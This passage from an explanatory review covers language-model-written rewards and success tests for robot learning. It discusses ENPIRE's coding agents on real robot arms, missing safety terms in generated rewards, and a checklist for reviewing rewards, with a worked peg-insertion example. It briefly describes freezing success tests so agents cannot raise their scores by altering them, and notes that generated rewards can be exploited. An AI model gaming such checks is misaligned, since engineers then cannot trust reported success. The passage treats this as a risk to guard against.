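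The scores for following instructions are less convincing than human ratings would have been, because one OpenAI model chose the rewards by looking at images and another graded the results in much the same way. The method also requires many training runs. Success on those two tasks rose from 20% with one candidate reward per round to 100% with eight, and five rounds of eight candidates take 40 runs. That is practical in a simulator but not on a single physical arm.

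### Coding agents with real robots

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) moved this cycle onto physical robots. They set up eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. The agents first built the tools for practising a task, including a way to reset the scene and a test of success. Xiao and colleagues then froze those tools, so the agents could not raise their score by changing the success test. The agents spent the rest of the time rewriting the training code to improve the policy.

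One task was to plug pins into a box with holes 4 mm across. The instruction asked for a reward of 1 if a pin was fully inserted and held in place, and 0 otherwise. The agent's test combined three kinds of evidence:

- Camera images show whether the tip of the pin lines up with the hole.
- The arm's joint readings give the height of the gripper, and so the depth of the pin.
- Estimates of force at the gripper show contact.

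Checking alignment and height together should rule out a pin that is standing beside its hole or resting on the rim, and the force estimate could help detect when the gripper has come down without its pin.

People still described the task, recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, set targets for the test's accuracy and speed, and judged whether the agents' tools worked. For another test, which checks whether a zip tie is fastened, they kept a labelled set of images that the agent could not train on. But the agent could study its mistakes on that set, so repeated revisions could still tailor the test to those images.

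The agents had to reach 50 successful pin insertions in a row. One robot-agent pair took more than an hour and a half to approach perfect success, while eight pairs working in parallel and sharing code took about 40 minutes. The largest single improvement, 10.8 percentage points, came from keeping the learned policy close to demonstrated behaviour. The best policies reached 99% success across tasks that included pin insertion and cutting a zip tie.

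The trials behind these figures each allowed eight retries. If tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 40% of them would complete 99% of trials. Xiao and colleagues rightly defend the measure on the grounds that recovering from a failure is a useful skill, but each failed try can also press a pin against the rim. Retries also give a faulty success test more chances to accept a failure. If the test wrongly accepted 5% of failed tries, nine failed tries would produce at least one false success 37% of the time. Fifty successes in a row are also weaker evidence when agents test many policies, since a policy with a true success rate of 95% has an 8% chance of achieving them.

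Because the robots ran unattended, much of their safety came from limits outside the reward. An attempt ended if the robot left a permitted region, and the gripper could squeeze only up to a set force. The force limit also restricts how hard the arm can push a pin along its length, because the pin slips once the push exceeds the friction from the two fingers. With a grip of 20 N and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the pin slips at 16 N. The force limit offers less protection if the fingers themselves hit the box.

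### Do generated rewards include safety terms?

There seems to be no published count of how often language models add safety terms that nobody requested. None of ARCHIE's ten rewards, which are printed in full, penalises contact force, although four of them read the force from the simulator into a variable they never use. The example reward in the prompt does the same, so the model may have copied the pattern. The prompt also includes advice to keep penalties "very small in absolute value" compared with positive rewards.

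The rewards also left out some explicit requests. One instruction was to avoid touching the upper cube of a tower, and another was to avoid touching a vial's carrier. Neither reward has a term for such contact, even though the prompt explains how to write one. Failure conditions with numbers were included more reliably. In the cube-lifting task, for example, moving the neighbouring cube by 5 mm ends the attempt, as the instruction required.

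RDA's first charger reward has no force term either. Its eight terms cover distances, angles, grasping and success, although the charger has the same 0.5 mm clearance as the 8 mm peg. The simulator description given to the model listed no contact force, and the prompt instructed the model not to assume any unlisted measurements. The model's later output called for "gentle" contact at the socket, but the model had no force reading with which to define "gentle".

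This is a small sample, and newer models may do better than GPT-4. For now, it is sensible to ask for safety explicitly. According to Lee and colleagues, *DrEureka* (2024), a successor to Eureka for physical robots, showed that safety instructions in the prompt make rewards harder to exploit. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) asks a language model to write a separate function that returns 1 for unsafe states, including near-violations, and 0 for safe ones. An engineer could use such a function as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process.

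A model that scores images can receive similar instructions. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need examples of bad behaviour, includes a prompt that lets a clear safety violation reduce the score to zero. The prompt can also list known failures for the task and warn the model not to assume that they happened. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) warns that generated rewards can look plausible and still be unsafe. It suggests having a second model or a formal checker examine them, and requiring human approval where safety is critical.

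### Reviewing a reward before training

Several of the mistakes above were detectable before any training, by adding up a few episodes or running the success test once. The following review would catch them, whoever or whatever wrote the reward:

1. List the outcome you want and all the bad outcomes you can think of.
2. Find a measurement for each. If there is none, add a sensor or a limit outside the reward.
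3. Run the success test on posed examples, including near misses.
4. Add up the reward over a whole episode for each outcome, and for a typical clumsy attempt early in training.
5. Repeat the sums with a different discount factor and time limit.
6. Take out of the reward any limit that no amount of progress should override, and enforce it separately.
7. If there is already a starting policy, score its recorded attempts and check for wrong-object failures.
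8. Freeze the success test, and have someone other than its author approve it.

Suppose a language model proposes a reward for the 8 mm peg task that gives 10 points for insertion, uses a shaping potential that starts at zero, and subtracts 0.2 points at each step for every newton of force above 7.5 N. The robot takes 15 steps a second for up to ten seconds. The bad outcomes include a jammed peg, a peg beside the socket, a violent insertion and a trapped hand. The simulator can measure all of these except the trapped hand, so preventing that requires a speed limit and a safety filter instead.

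The posed examples should include a seated peg, a peg stuck 3 mm short, a peg standing beside the socket, and a gripper that has slid down a stuck peg to its final height. The test should accept only the seated peg. A test based on the gripper's height alone would also accept the last example.

The table gives the undiscounted total reward for several outcomes, with the proposed weight and with a weight ten times smaller. Shaping adds nothing to these totals because the potential is zero at both ends of the episode.

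| Outcome | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle insertion, never above 7.5 N | 10 | 10 |
| Insertion after one second at 12 N | −3.5 | 8.7 |
| Insertion after two steps at 40 N | −3 | 8.7 |
| Hovering, or leaving the peg beside the socket | 0 | 0 |
| Early attempt: one second at 10 N, one success in ten | −6.5 | 0.25 |

With the proposed weight, an early attempt scores worse than hovering, so the policy would probably learn to stay away from the rim. The smaller weight makes early attempts worthwhile, but it also reduces the penalty for a 40 N shove to only 1.3 points.

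Another problem with the smaller weight is that the best policy depends on the discount factor. Suppose a gentle insertion takes 45 steps and a shove takes 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gentle insertion is worth 6.4 points and the shove 7.1, so the best policy is to shove. With 0.999, they are worth 9.6 and 8.5, so the gentle insertion is better.

The engineer could therefore use a weight of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.999, and have the controller limit the arm's speed and cap its commanded force at 12 N. If breakage tests show that the socket can't withstand 12 N, the cap has to be lower. A colleague should then try to add outcomes to the table, since the person who wrote it is unlikely to notice what is missing.
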